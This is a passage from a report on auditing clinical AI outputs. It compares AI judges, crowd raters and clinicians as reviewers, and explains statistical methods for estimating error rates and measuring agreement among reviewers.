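The trigger worked well for reported bleeds but much less well for all-clears. With bleeds in 5% of patients, checking the flagged scans raised accuracy on reported bleeds by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on 0.14% of scans. At the same prevalence, accuracy on all-clears rose by only 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4%. That result is disappointing because a wrong all-clear can send a patient with a bleed home. Both calculations assume that the radiologist always corrects an error once alerted to it.

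*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same work, adds that the monitor's performance varied with patients' sex, age and race. The monitor also needs new labelled scans for training each time it is put to a new use. The gains from adding scans levelled off at around 10,000, and few hospitals could label that many for every product they buy.

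### The risk of an error and the value of reviewing it

A reviewer's time may do more good on an error that is easy to correct than on a more likely error that nobody can correct. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by how easily someone could correct it and by how serious the error would be, then dividing by the cost of review.

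Their test was a benchmark built on public data, with no clinical outputs or human reviewers. It had 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and half the answers contained planted errors. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value each caught close to 144 wrong answers. But the evidence supplied with the questions was enough to correct about 102 of those caught by the review-value ranking, compared with 43 for the risk ranking.

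This ranking sent reviewers nearly all the altered numbers but none of the answers that claimed more than the evidence supported. When the researchers weighted errors by severity, it left more harm unreviewed than the risk ranking did. The benchmark also counted only corrections, although a clinician who can't correct a message before release can still refuse to send it. A hospital that adopted the formula unchanged might catch more wrong doses but fewer messages that fail to ask an important question. The basic idea seems sound, but for safety-critical outputs, a reviewer's ability to block an output should probably count as much as the ability to fix it.

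### How accurate is an AI judge?

An AI judge can read every output at little cost and flag the ones experts should check. How much this helps depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, July 2026) measured both against physicians.

Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered medical questions, many of which lacked details that a doctor would need. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, served as the judge and had to flag unsafe overconfidence, meaning a definite diagnosis or treatment plan that the information didn't support. Three physicians rated samples of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

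In a sample of 120 answers, the AI judge flagged 44% as unsafe, while a majority of physicians rated 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged every answer the physicians considered unsafe, but its positive predictive value was only 15%. These percentages imply about 8 true positives among 53 flags and a specificity of about 60%.

Eight unsafe answers are too few to measure sensitivity well, so Afrasyab selected another 72 answers from the conditions most likely to produce unsafe ones, without looking at the judge's verdicts. The physicians could assess 66 of them, and the majority called six unsafe. The judge caught all six, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 61% to 100%). When one physician's objection was enough to count an answer as unsafe, the judge caught seven of eight. Specificity was 55%.

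Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of a further 90 answers. This physician had rated 88% of them unsafe, compared with 6% in the first sample, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The physician also marked none of the answers as cut off or garbled, while the other two marked 17 and 19. The exclusion looks justified, and it probably changed few majority verdicts, because the other two agreed on 97% of the answers they could assess and would have outvoted the third. But a hospital that hired only one reviewer could have ended up relying on this physician's ratings.

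The result also depended heavily on the choice of judge. Claude Sonnet 5 rated 3,534 of the same answers, including 1,147 that it labeled safe and GPT-5.4-nano labeled unsafe. The reverse happened only 15 times. The two remaining physicians agreed with Sonnet in all 46 of these disagreements that they could assess.

Afrasyab also tested a prompt that told the models to list missing evidence and to hold back when they had too little evidence. The prompt cut the rate of unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 according to the other, so a vendor could nearly double the safety improvement it reports by choosing the judge that showed the larger drop.

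### What the judge saves as a first screen

If clinicians read only the answers that GPT-5.4-nano flagged, they would read 44% of the total. In 10,000 answers like these, they would find all of the roughly 670 unsafe ones if the judge's true sensitivity is 100%. If it is 61%, the bottom of the confidence interval, they would miss about 260.

If clinicians could review only 500 answers, they would find about 33 unsafe ones by reading at random and 75 by reading those the AI judge flagged. That is a little over twice as many, which is a useful but modest gain for a judge that missed no unsafe answers.

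The result is nearly the same when errors are rarer. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a judge with the same accuracy still flags about 40% of the pool, and nearly all of the flagged outputs are safe. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe output, clinicians would need to read about 1,200 flagged outputs instead of 2,995 random ones.

A judge that flags fewer outputs can save experts much more reading. Sonnet's specificity was 98% on the 44 answers where Afrasyab could check it, but only one of these was unsafe, so its sensitivity is unknown. Suppose a judge has that specificity and catches half of all unsafe outputs. In a pool of 10,000 outputs with ten unsafe, it would flag about 205, and clinicians who read those would find five of the ten. They would have to read about 5,000 outputs at random to find as many. This judge is therefore much better than random sampling for an audit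 meant to collect examples of failures. If it were the only screen before release, the other five unsafe outputs would get through.

### Better and worse results elsewhere

How well AI judges agree with experts depends heavily on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered 134 studies and found that judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, with large differences between tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. On the hardest tasks, judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, so a low score there may reflect disagreement among physicians rather than poor judging.

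The evidence behind these scores is often limited. Of the 49 studies in the second review, 13 used no human experts to check the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested the judge for any kind of bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

AI judges can be less reliable on safety than on other criteria. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI judges came within one point of clinicians' scores 93% of the time for conversational quality but only 79% of the time for clinical safety. Its safety scores averaged almost a full point below the clinicians', so it was too strict, like GPT-5.4-nano. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges brought little improvement. The paper recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion,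 since a judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be poor at spotting a dangerous treatment.

High agreement between AI judges and people means little when unsafe outputs are rare. In Afrasyab's sample of 120, a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with the physicians 93% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, which caught every unsafe answer, agreed with them about 63% of the time. The same caution applies to the highest figures in a 2025 study by Diekmann and colleagues, cited in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), in which AI judges and people gave the same verdict 68% to 99% of the time on eight aspects of safety. Anyone choosing a judge for safety review would learn more from its sensitivity and specificity, along with the number of unsafe outputs in the test.

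### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A biased judge can still help to estimate an error rate if clinicians check a random sample of its verdicts:

corrected rate = judge's rate over all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the reviewed sample

Each verdict is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose an AI judge flags a material error in 3,000 of 10,000 notes (30%). Clinicians review 400 randomly chosen notes and find errors in 80 (20%), while the judge flagged 112 of the same 400 (28%). The clinicians' verdicts average 8 percentage points lower than the judge's, so the corrected rate is 30% minus 8 points, or 22%. This is higher than the clinicians' 20% because the judge flagged a smaller share of notes in the sample than in the whole pool, which suggests that the sample had slightly fewer errors than the pool.

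This removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause, because the average difference in a random sample estimates the judge's average error across the whole pool. If the auditors oversampled some strata, they weight each difference by 1 divided by that note's chance of selection, as before. If the judge and the clinicians disagreed on 40 of the 400 notes, the standard error falls from 2.0 points to about 1.6.

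The simple formula can also make the estimate worse. GPT-5.4-nano disagreed with the physicians on about 38% of answers, while only 6.7% were unsafe. Adding its verdicts this way would make the estimate so noisy that clinicians would need almost four times as many reviews as they would without the judge. Converting each verdict into a prediction first avoids this. Since 15% of this judge's flags were right, a flagged answer would count as 0.15 of an unsafe answer and an unflagged one as zero.

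Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews this approach saves. If the judge reads N outputs and clinicians review a random share π of them, the variance of the corrected estimate (its standard error squared) is about

(σ² / N) × [1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 − R²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the clinicians' verdicts, and R² is the share of that variance that the judge's predictions explain. The estimate is as precise as if clinicians had read all N outputs when R² is 1, and as precise as one from their sample alone when R² is 0.

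In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human reviews without a judge needs only 65 if the judge reads 2,000 outputs and R² is 0.7. Having the judge read more outputs brings diminishing returns. However many it reads, the number of human reviews can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60. For an audit that would otherwise need 500 reviews, with a judge that reads 10,000 outputs, the formula gives:

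| R² | Human reviews needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | none |
| 0.09 | 458 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 257 | 49% |
| 0.7 | 156 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 53 | 89% |

The second row is GPT-5.4-nano, whose R² in the sample of 120 works out to about 0.09. Used as a screen, it cuts the reading by more than half, but it reduces the number of reviews needed to estimate the error rate by only 8%.

Clinicians can reduce the number of reviews a little further by concentrating on the outputs where the judge is least reliable. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The most efficient design needs 94 human reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Reviewing the same share of both groups would take about 101. The reduction is largest when the judge is much better on one group than on the other, but it reached only 12.9% in Kim's calculations.

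### Deciding output by output

Ham and colleagues' extension of the sequential test, published in September 2026, makes these choices one output at a time, sending each output either to the AI judge or straight to a human. If the judge's report leaves enough doubt, the program can still send the output to a human. It stops when the evidence is decisive. If the outputs run out first, it applies a fixed test chosen in advance.

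The saving depends on how much more a human review costs than an AI verdict. In the paper's simulations, the program had to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%, using an AI judge with 80% sensitivity and specificity. When a human review cost ten times as much as an AI verdict, the program saved 36% compared with the cheaper of using only humans or only AI. It saved nothing when a human review cost twice as much, because it was simpler to ask a human every time, or when it cost 50 times as much, because the program relied almost entirely on the judge.

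Five minutes of a physician's time probably costs well over 50 times as much as an AI verdict. At that cost ratio, the method would rely heavily on the judge in many hospitals, and the reliability of the conclusion would depend on how accurately they know the judge's error rates. Hospitals that don't know these rates need a pilot in which a human and the judge assess the same outputs until there are enough safe and unsafe examples to estimate them. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting 50 unsafe examples would take about 50,000 human reviews, far more than most audit budgets would cover.

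### When the saving disappears

Rare errors also weaken the statistical correction. When one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a judge that catches every unsafe output and has 99% specificity still reaches an R² of only about 0.09, because most of its flags are false alarms. Kim also warns that a pilot can overestimate R², which leaves the main study with too few human reviews. This could easily happen if the pilot includes only a few unsafe outputs.

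A good AI judge can still make rare errors easier to find, but it can't guarantee that the outputs it passes are safe. Clinicians would need to review about 3,000 unflagged outputs, and find none unsafe, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged outputs is unsafe. Without a judge, they would need the same number of reviews to show this for the whole pool.

The judge may also miss the same errors as the model it reviews. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that a judge from the same family as the reviewed model probably shares much of its training data and the same gaps in knowledge. If both models lack information about a drug interaction, the judge will pass the error, and their agreement will look like confirmation. In 27 of the 49 studies they reviewed, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family. None of the studies tested whether the judge considered the individual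 patient's history, which is often what makes a reasonable-sounding recommendation dangerous.

Using a different family of models should help, but it doesn't remove the problem. The five Stanford models varied in design and came from a different developer than the product they monitored, yet all five agreed with it on 23% of its errors. Radiologists who reviewed only the disagreements would have found none of these errors, but re-reading a random 100 of the scans on which all the models agreed would have found eight or nine on average.

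Kim's method works even if the judge consistently misses some kinds of error, because the clinicians' random sample includes outputs that the judge passed. But the method treats the clinicians' verdicts as correct. If the clinicians also overlook missing allergies, the corrected error rate won't include those errors.

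## Can crowd raters replace clinicians?

Clinicians' time is the main cost of the audits described so far, and crowd raters charge much less. Crowds have matched experts on some narrow image-labelling tasks, but they miss many errors in medical text, and adding more raters does not always help.

In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people to look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, an early medical language model from Google. Eleven were physicians, nine were health equity experts, and 262 were consumers with no medical training, drawn from US survey panels. Bias included stereotypes, advice that was wrong for some groups of patients, and failure to correct a prejudiced question.

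Physicians, equity experts and consumers all rated answers to 240 questions, 100 of which came from a collection written to provoke biased answers. Physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. By majority vote within each group, consumers reported bias more often than either of the other groups.

Without reference labels, the consumers' higher rate is hard to interpret. They may have noticed bias that the experts missed, or flagged answers they were unsure about. The rate also depended on who took part, since younger consumers reported more bias than older ones, and Black consumers more than white ones.

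How much the two expert groups differed depended on the task. Across seven full sets of adversarial questions, physicians and equity experts reported bias at similar rates, 14.1% and 12.6%. They differed more when comparing Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor, Med-PaLM, on 1,061 ordinary health questions. Physicians saw less bias in the newer model's answer 2.9% of the time and more bias 1.1% of the time, so a panel of physicians alone would have concluded that the two models were almost equally biased. Equity experts saw less bias in the newer model's answer 19.3% of the time and more bias 2.0% of the time.

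### Trust in wrong answers

Consumers can draw on their own experience to recognise bias, but they often can't tell whether medical advice is correct. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer them too. Four physicians sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

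| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers, which would have been their sensitivity as reviewers. They rejected doctors' answers at least as often, perhaps because they found them harder to understand.

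A paid crowd would probably do better than 13%, because these readers imagined themselves as the patient and nobody asked them to find errors or look anything up. Some of the low-accuracy answers may also have been harmless, since the category included answers that most physicians marked "maybe" accurate. But newer models write more fluently than GPT-3, which probably makes their mistakes harder for lay readers to notice.

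### Raters who know what to look for

Lay raters with a checklist still miss a lot. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), 94 US adults rated GPT-5.6's replies to people who had described their distress on Reddit. One checklist item was endorsement, meaning agreement with the poster's view of what caused the problem or who was in the wrong. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it might also entrench a harmful interpretation.

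Two clinically trained annotators independently coded 60 of the replies. Both found endorsement in 30 instances, and the majority of about three lay raters identified 18 of these, a sensitivity of 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Specificity was 86%. The annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, so part of the problem may be that the concept is vague.

The lay raters' helpfulness scores alone would have revealed even less. The model endorsed the writer's view more often when told to reply as a friend than as a therapist, but lay raters scored the two kinds of reply almost equally for helpfulness, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

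In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) compared general practitioners with crowd raters who had passed an online platform's fact-checking tests. Both groups judged 834 passages from chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Earlier reviewers had disagreed with one another or with an AI judge about nearly all of these passages. Both groups saw the earlier comments, and the crowd raters also had to find published evidence.

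| | Fact-checker found an error | Fact-checker found no error |
|---|---|---|
| GP found an error | 66.4% | 17.9% |
| GP found no error | 9.1% | 6.6% |

Measured against the GPs' verdicts, the fact-checkers had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 42%. They agreed with the GPs on 73% of passages, while pairs of GPs agreed with each other on 81%. A rater who flagged every passage would have agreed with the GPs more often than the fact-checkers did, on 84% of passages.

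### Students and other semi-experts

The earlier reviewers in Cecil and Freedman's study included AI researchers, medical professionals and students training for medical professions. All three groups read the chatbots' answers without hints. The AI researchers caught 37% of the errors, the students 22% and the medical professionals 12%, measured against a reference that included the GPs' later verdicts.

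This does not mean that AI researchers know more medicine, since the groups read different passages and some of the errors were wrong citations, which reviewers were not required to check. The AI researchers and students also had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. A hospital might therefore gain more from making its reviewers look things up than from hiring better-qualified ones, but a proper test would give every group the same passages and rules.

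Comparisons that include nurses or pharmacists seem to be rare. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), a review of 71 healthcare studies, found that the most common evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty. Pharmacists would be an obvious choice for checking prescription renewals.

### Why crowds do better with images

The best results for crowds come from labelling medical images. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (2024), Duggan, Jin and colleagues asked users of a phone app whether ultrasound clips showed no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged ones. B-lines are bright streaks that can indicate congestion in the lungs. Anyone could take part, and the most accurate users won small cash prizes. Some of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which runs the app.

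The app mixed in clips with settled answers to teach and score users. It counted a user's vote only while that user was getting at least 80% of these clips right. Of 426 users, 114 contributed votes that counted.

On 198 test clips, the crowd's most popular answer matched the consensus of six experts 87.9% of the time, while individual experts averaged 85.0%. That difference could be due to chance. But each expert helped form the consensus, which raised the experts' scores. When the researchers compared each expert with the other five, the crowd scored 87.4% and the experts 80.8%.

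The crowd identified only half of the clips with separate B-lines, a weakness that matters for safety. Experts identified 64%, but with only 36 such clips, the difference could also be due to chance. The overall score doesn't show this weakness because the crowd was almost perfect on clips with no B-lines, which made up 70% of the test. Of the users whose votes counted, 53% reported medical experience, so the crowd was not entirely lay.

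Several features made the task suitable for a crowd. The question was narrow, and the clip contained everything needed to answer it. Because there were settled answers, the app could train users and drop those who did poorly. Each test clip received about 41 usable votes, although seven would have worked nearly as well. *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs* describes similar training, in which raters outlined diseased skin on eight practice photographs and saw an expert's outline after each attempt.

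The safety of a drafted message is a much broader question, and the answer may depend on facts the message leaves out. A hospital could still score its raters by seeding the outputs with known errors, but clinicians would have to write and check those errors first.

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) found in *CleanPatrick* that how often crowd raters agree with clinicians depends heavily on the question. They had 933 crowd workers, screened for medical knowledge, check a collection of 16,577 skin photographs. Three dermatologists then checked a sample of 400 items for each question. The crowd agreed with the dermatologists' majority 96% of the time both on whether a photograph belonged in the collection and on whether two photographs were near-copies. Agreement was only 67% on whether the diagnosis was clearly wrong, a question on which the dermatologists also often disagreed with one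 another.

### Combining votes

The simplest way to combine votes is to follow the majority. If five raters each have a 70% chance of catching an error, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three catch it is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The terms give the chances that exactly three, four and five raters catch the error. If each rater has only a 40% chance, the same calculation gives 0.32, so the majority does worse than a single rater. Adding raters widens the gap:

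| Number of raters | Majority catches the error if each has a 70% chance | Majority catches it if each has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Voting can work well when raters are mostly right. In *Crowdsourced human-based computational approach for tagging peripheral blood smear sample images* (2025), combining five workers' labels for blood cells raised the F-measure, a score based on sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 0.78 to 0.88. The best automated method in the comparison reached 0.95.

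Shared misconceptions limit how many errors a majority vote can catch. Suppose three-quarters of errors are obvious, and each rater catches 90% of them. The rest match a common false belief, and each rater catches only 10% of those. Each rater then catches 70% of all errors on average. A majority vote of five raters would catch 75%, compared with 84% if each rater had the same 70% chance of catching every error. Even a thousand raters would catch only 75%, because the majority would still miss nearly all the errors that match the false belief.

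Experts can share misconceptions too. One Med-PaLM 2 answer repeated the myth that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness. In Pfohl and colleagues' study, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it, so a majority vote in either group would have passed the answer.

One remedy is to send an output to a clinician if any rater flags it. With five raters who each have a 40% chance of catching an error, this rule catches 92% of errors. But if each rater also wrongly flags 10% of safe outputs, clinicians would have to read 41% of the safe outputs, compared with about 1% under majority voting.

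Another remedy is to give more weight to raters who are usually right. If a rater is right with probability p, whether or not there is an error, and raters make mistakes independently, the best weight is log(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses. One 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters who all disagree with that rater.

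When unsafe outputs are rare, this formula would give a very high weight to a rater who marks every output as safe, so it is better to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity separately.

Gröger and colleagues estimated the raters' abilities from the votes themselves. In their model, the probability that rater a answers yes about image i is

1 / (1 + e^(−c_a × b_i))

Here c_a is the rater's ability. It is positive for a skilled rater, zero for one who guesses, and negative for one who is usually wrong. The model counts votes from raters with negative ability in reverse. The sign of b_i gives the correct answer, and its size shows how easy the image is. Software then finds the values of c_a and b_i that best fit all the votes.

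This method can work without known answers, but it can't correct a misconception that most raters share. The few raters who know better would keep disagreeing with the rest, so the model would rate their skill as low and give their answers less weight. Scoring raters on cases that experts have already settled avoids this, provided some of those cases test for the misconception.

### What lay people can judge

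Lay raters are good judges of whether they understand an answer, whether its tone is kind, and whether they would act on it. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI answers. A physician rating only accuracy could easily miss that problem.

Crowd raters can also report what offends them or seems unfair. A majority vote on these questions can be misleading, because a group that makes up a tenth of the raters will be outvoted whenever it alone objects. Reporting the results by age and ethnicity would preserve those objections.

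Patients know things about their own care that outside raters do not. *MEDEC* (2024) cites a US survey in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those thought it was serious. A patient can often tell that a note records an allergy they don't have, but a crowd rater would have no reason to doubt it.

Most lay people can't judge whether a dose is too high, whether two drugs interact, or whether a symptom needs attention the same day. Omissions are probably the hardest errors for them to notice.

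Lay and clinical ratings are most useful together. An unsafe answer does harm only if someone acts on it, so a hospital could have clinicians judge whether each answer in a sample is correct and lay raters judge whether they would follow it. Whoever fixes the system should start with the wrong answers that lay raters are most willing to follow.

### Cost and speed

Crowds can work quickly. Duggan and colleagues collected their 99,238 votes in 138 hours. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* cites a study by Heim and colleagues in which a crowd outlined organs on CT scans about as well as a radiologist and up to 350 times faster.

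The savings from using crowd raters can be smaller than they look. The prizes in the ultrasound contest came to $1,100, or 46 cents a clip, excluding the cost of running the app. The experts classified about four clips a minute, so at the $130 an hour that Cecil and Freedman paid GPs, one expert's reading would cost about 56 cents a clip.

Clinicians take much longer to check text. For *VeriFact* (2025), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements against patients' records. Three clinicians judged each statement, taking about 2.4 minutes per judgment. The work would cost about $210,000 at $130 an hour, or about $49,000 at the $30 an hour that Cecil and Freedman paid fact-checkers.

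Paying several crowd raters for each output offsets much of this difference. Suppose three lay raters read each of 10,000 drafted messages, 2% of which are unsafe, and clinicians read only the messages that the majority flags. If the majority is as accurate as Chi and colleagues' raters were on endorsement, it will flag about 1,490 messages and miss 80 of the 200 unsafe ones. At 2.4 minutes per judgment, the crowd would cost $36,000 and the clinicians $7,800, for a total of $43,800. Clinicians could read all 10,000 messages for $52,000, so the hospital would save about 16% while letting 40% of the unsafe messages through. Cheaper raters would save more, but an AI judge could do the same screening for much less.

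Crowd raters may also use AI themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which did not involve medical texts, disabled copying and pasting to discourage this. Its crowd workers still agreed less with other human annotators than language models did.

### Showing patients' data to outsiders

Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from using a crowd. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a hospital can share identifiable records with a contractor for quality review if the contractor signs an agreement to protect them. Such agreements are hard to extend to thousands of anonymous workers on a public platform, so the hospital would usually have to remove identifying details before sharing the records.

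Removing identifying information is fairly easy for some images. Duggan and colleagues did it with software for their ultrasound clips, and their ethics board did not require patients' consent. The text studies avoided hospital records, so none of them tested how well a crowd can check a real patient's note. Cecil and Freedman used invented questions, Chi and colleagues public Reddit posts, and Shekar and colleagues anonymous questions from a website.

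Removing identifying details from a medical record can also remove information a rater needs. One of HIPAA's two de-identification standards requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names and nearly all exact dates. Without the dates, a rater may not notice that a blood test is too old to support a prescription renewal. Recordings of consultations are especially hard to share because voices can identify people, and speakers mention names and places. But an outside rater would need the recording to find out what an AI-written note had left out.

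## How far do experts agree, and how many should read each output?

Clinicians with the full record can still disagree about whether an output is safe. A hospital that relies on one clinician's verdict can't tell how often a colleague would disagree. Published evaluations are often little help, because many use small panels and few report how well the raters agreed.

In the 71 studies Yang and colleagues reviewed, 22 panels had one or two raters, 25 had three to five, and 21 had six or more. In 51 of the studies, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty. Only 12 studies rated answers for potential harm. The "reliability" in the review's title means the trustworthiness of the AI's answers, and the reviewers did not collect statistics on rater agreement. The studies' most frequently reported limitation was the subjectivity of human evaluation.

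Earlier studies were similar. Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies for the QUEST framework and found that those on clinical decision support had a median of two raters and 22 outputs. They counted five studies that used Cohen's kappa and three that used the intraclass correlation, the two common measures of agreement.

QUEST recommends six raters and at least 130 outputs for clinical uses. The 130 comes from the upper range of sample sizes in earlier studies, not from a calculation of how many outputs a safety review needs. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 130 outputs would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 2.3%.

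### Measuring agreement

Suppose two clinicians each read the same 1,000 outputs:

| | Second clinician flags it | Second clinician passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician flags it | 10 | 10 |
| First clinician passes it | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%. But each flags only 2% of outputs, so they would agree on most of them even if they flagged at random. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

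κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two clinicians who each flagged 2% of outputs at random would both flag 0.02 × 0.02 of them and both pass 0.98 × 0.98, so p_e is 0.9608. With an observed agreement of 0.98, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more raters.

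For scores on a scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its most common form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between raters + remaining error)

If some raters are consistently stricter than others, the second term grows and the ICC falls.

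### Why rare errors make agreement hard to read

The 98% and the 0.49 describe the same verdicts, but neither directly shows the main problem, which is that when one clinician flagged an output, the other flagged it only half the time. If all 30 flagged outputs were unsafe, each clinician caught half of the errors that the other found. If they also missed errors independently, each had a sensitivity of 50%, which implies 40 unsafe outputs in all, including ten that both passed. If both tended to miss the same difficult errors, the number that both passed would be higher than ten.

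Kappa also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. For example, two reviewers might each have 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity and make mistakes independently. When 20% of outputs are unsafe, they agree on 85% of outputs and their kappa is 0.51. When 2% are unsafe, they agree on 90%, but kappa falls to 0.16, even though their sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. So a kappa from a sample that auditors filled with risky outputs can't be compared with one from a random sample.

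Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most answers. In *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*, three reviewers agreed completely on 245 of 250 answers about care after surgery, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.609. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.18 to 0.86, because few answers failed or divided the reviewers. *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models* asked ear, nose and throat consultants whether an AI answer would have changed their own decision. They all gave the same reply in 91.7% of cases, but kappa was −0.028, slightly worse than chance.

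The ICC has a similar weakness when nearly all outputs get high scores, because there is little real variation to detect. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of advice for women after childbirth, found poor reliability for correctness and safety on standard questions, where most answers scored well. The experts found it easier to tell answers apart when the questions came from real consultations.

Some researchers add a measure that is less sensitive to rare errors, such as Gwet's AC1, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports beside kappa. On the 1,000 outputs above, AC1 would be a reassuring 0.98, even though the clinicians shared only half of their flags. For a safety review, the four counts in the table are more useful than any single coefficient.

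### How closely clinicians agree on safety

Agreement on safety varies widely, even between studies with similar designs. In each of two studies, five raters judged whether AI answers about diabetes complications were safe. Fleiss' kappa was 0.854 in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, which covered kidney disease, and 0.581 in *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*, which covered eye disease. Differences in the raters, the criteria or the share of unsafe answers could explain the gap.

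Two specialists reached an ICC of 0.90 when rating safety in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*. Agreement was lower in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, where four clinical raters assessed replies to patients in Nigeria. They agreed less on safety than on any other quality they rated, with a kappa of 0.50 for replies written with AI help and 0.44 for those written without it.

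Raters' confidence is a poor guide to whether they will agree. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026), 62 Brazilian prescribers scored instructions for taking medicines. Their median confidence in their ability to judge a case was 100 out of 100, yet the variability between raters ranged from 4.2% to 85.8%.

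### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

The largest set of physician verdicts comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI replies to health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether a reply met a written criterion. Exactly two physicians judged nearly every case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to a little under 0.4. When the criterion was about emergency referrals, physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases.

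Borgohain and Mariathas also quote OpenAI's figure of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. This is lower than one would expect from the split rate, probably because OpenAI used a score that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

Missing context was the clearest cause of disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information the user could have supplied, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer. Physicians can apparently agree that a reply handles an open medical question well, but they fill in missing facts differently.

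Whether a criterion called for a value judgment mattered less. Physicians disagreed more when it did, but this and two measures of length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Specialty had no clear effect, since no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably and physicians did not seem to agree more on cases in their own field. The test of that last point was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had rated.

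Removing the votes of the seven most unusual raters lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict and lenient physicians were not the main cause of disagreement. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, and even missing context accounts for only about 3% of it. Some may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, but this can't be measured in HealthBench because no physician judged the same case twice. The paper cites a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

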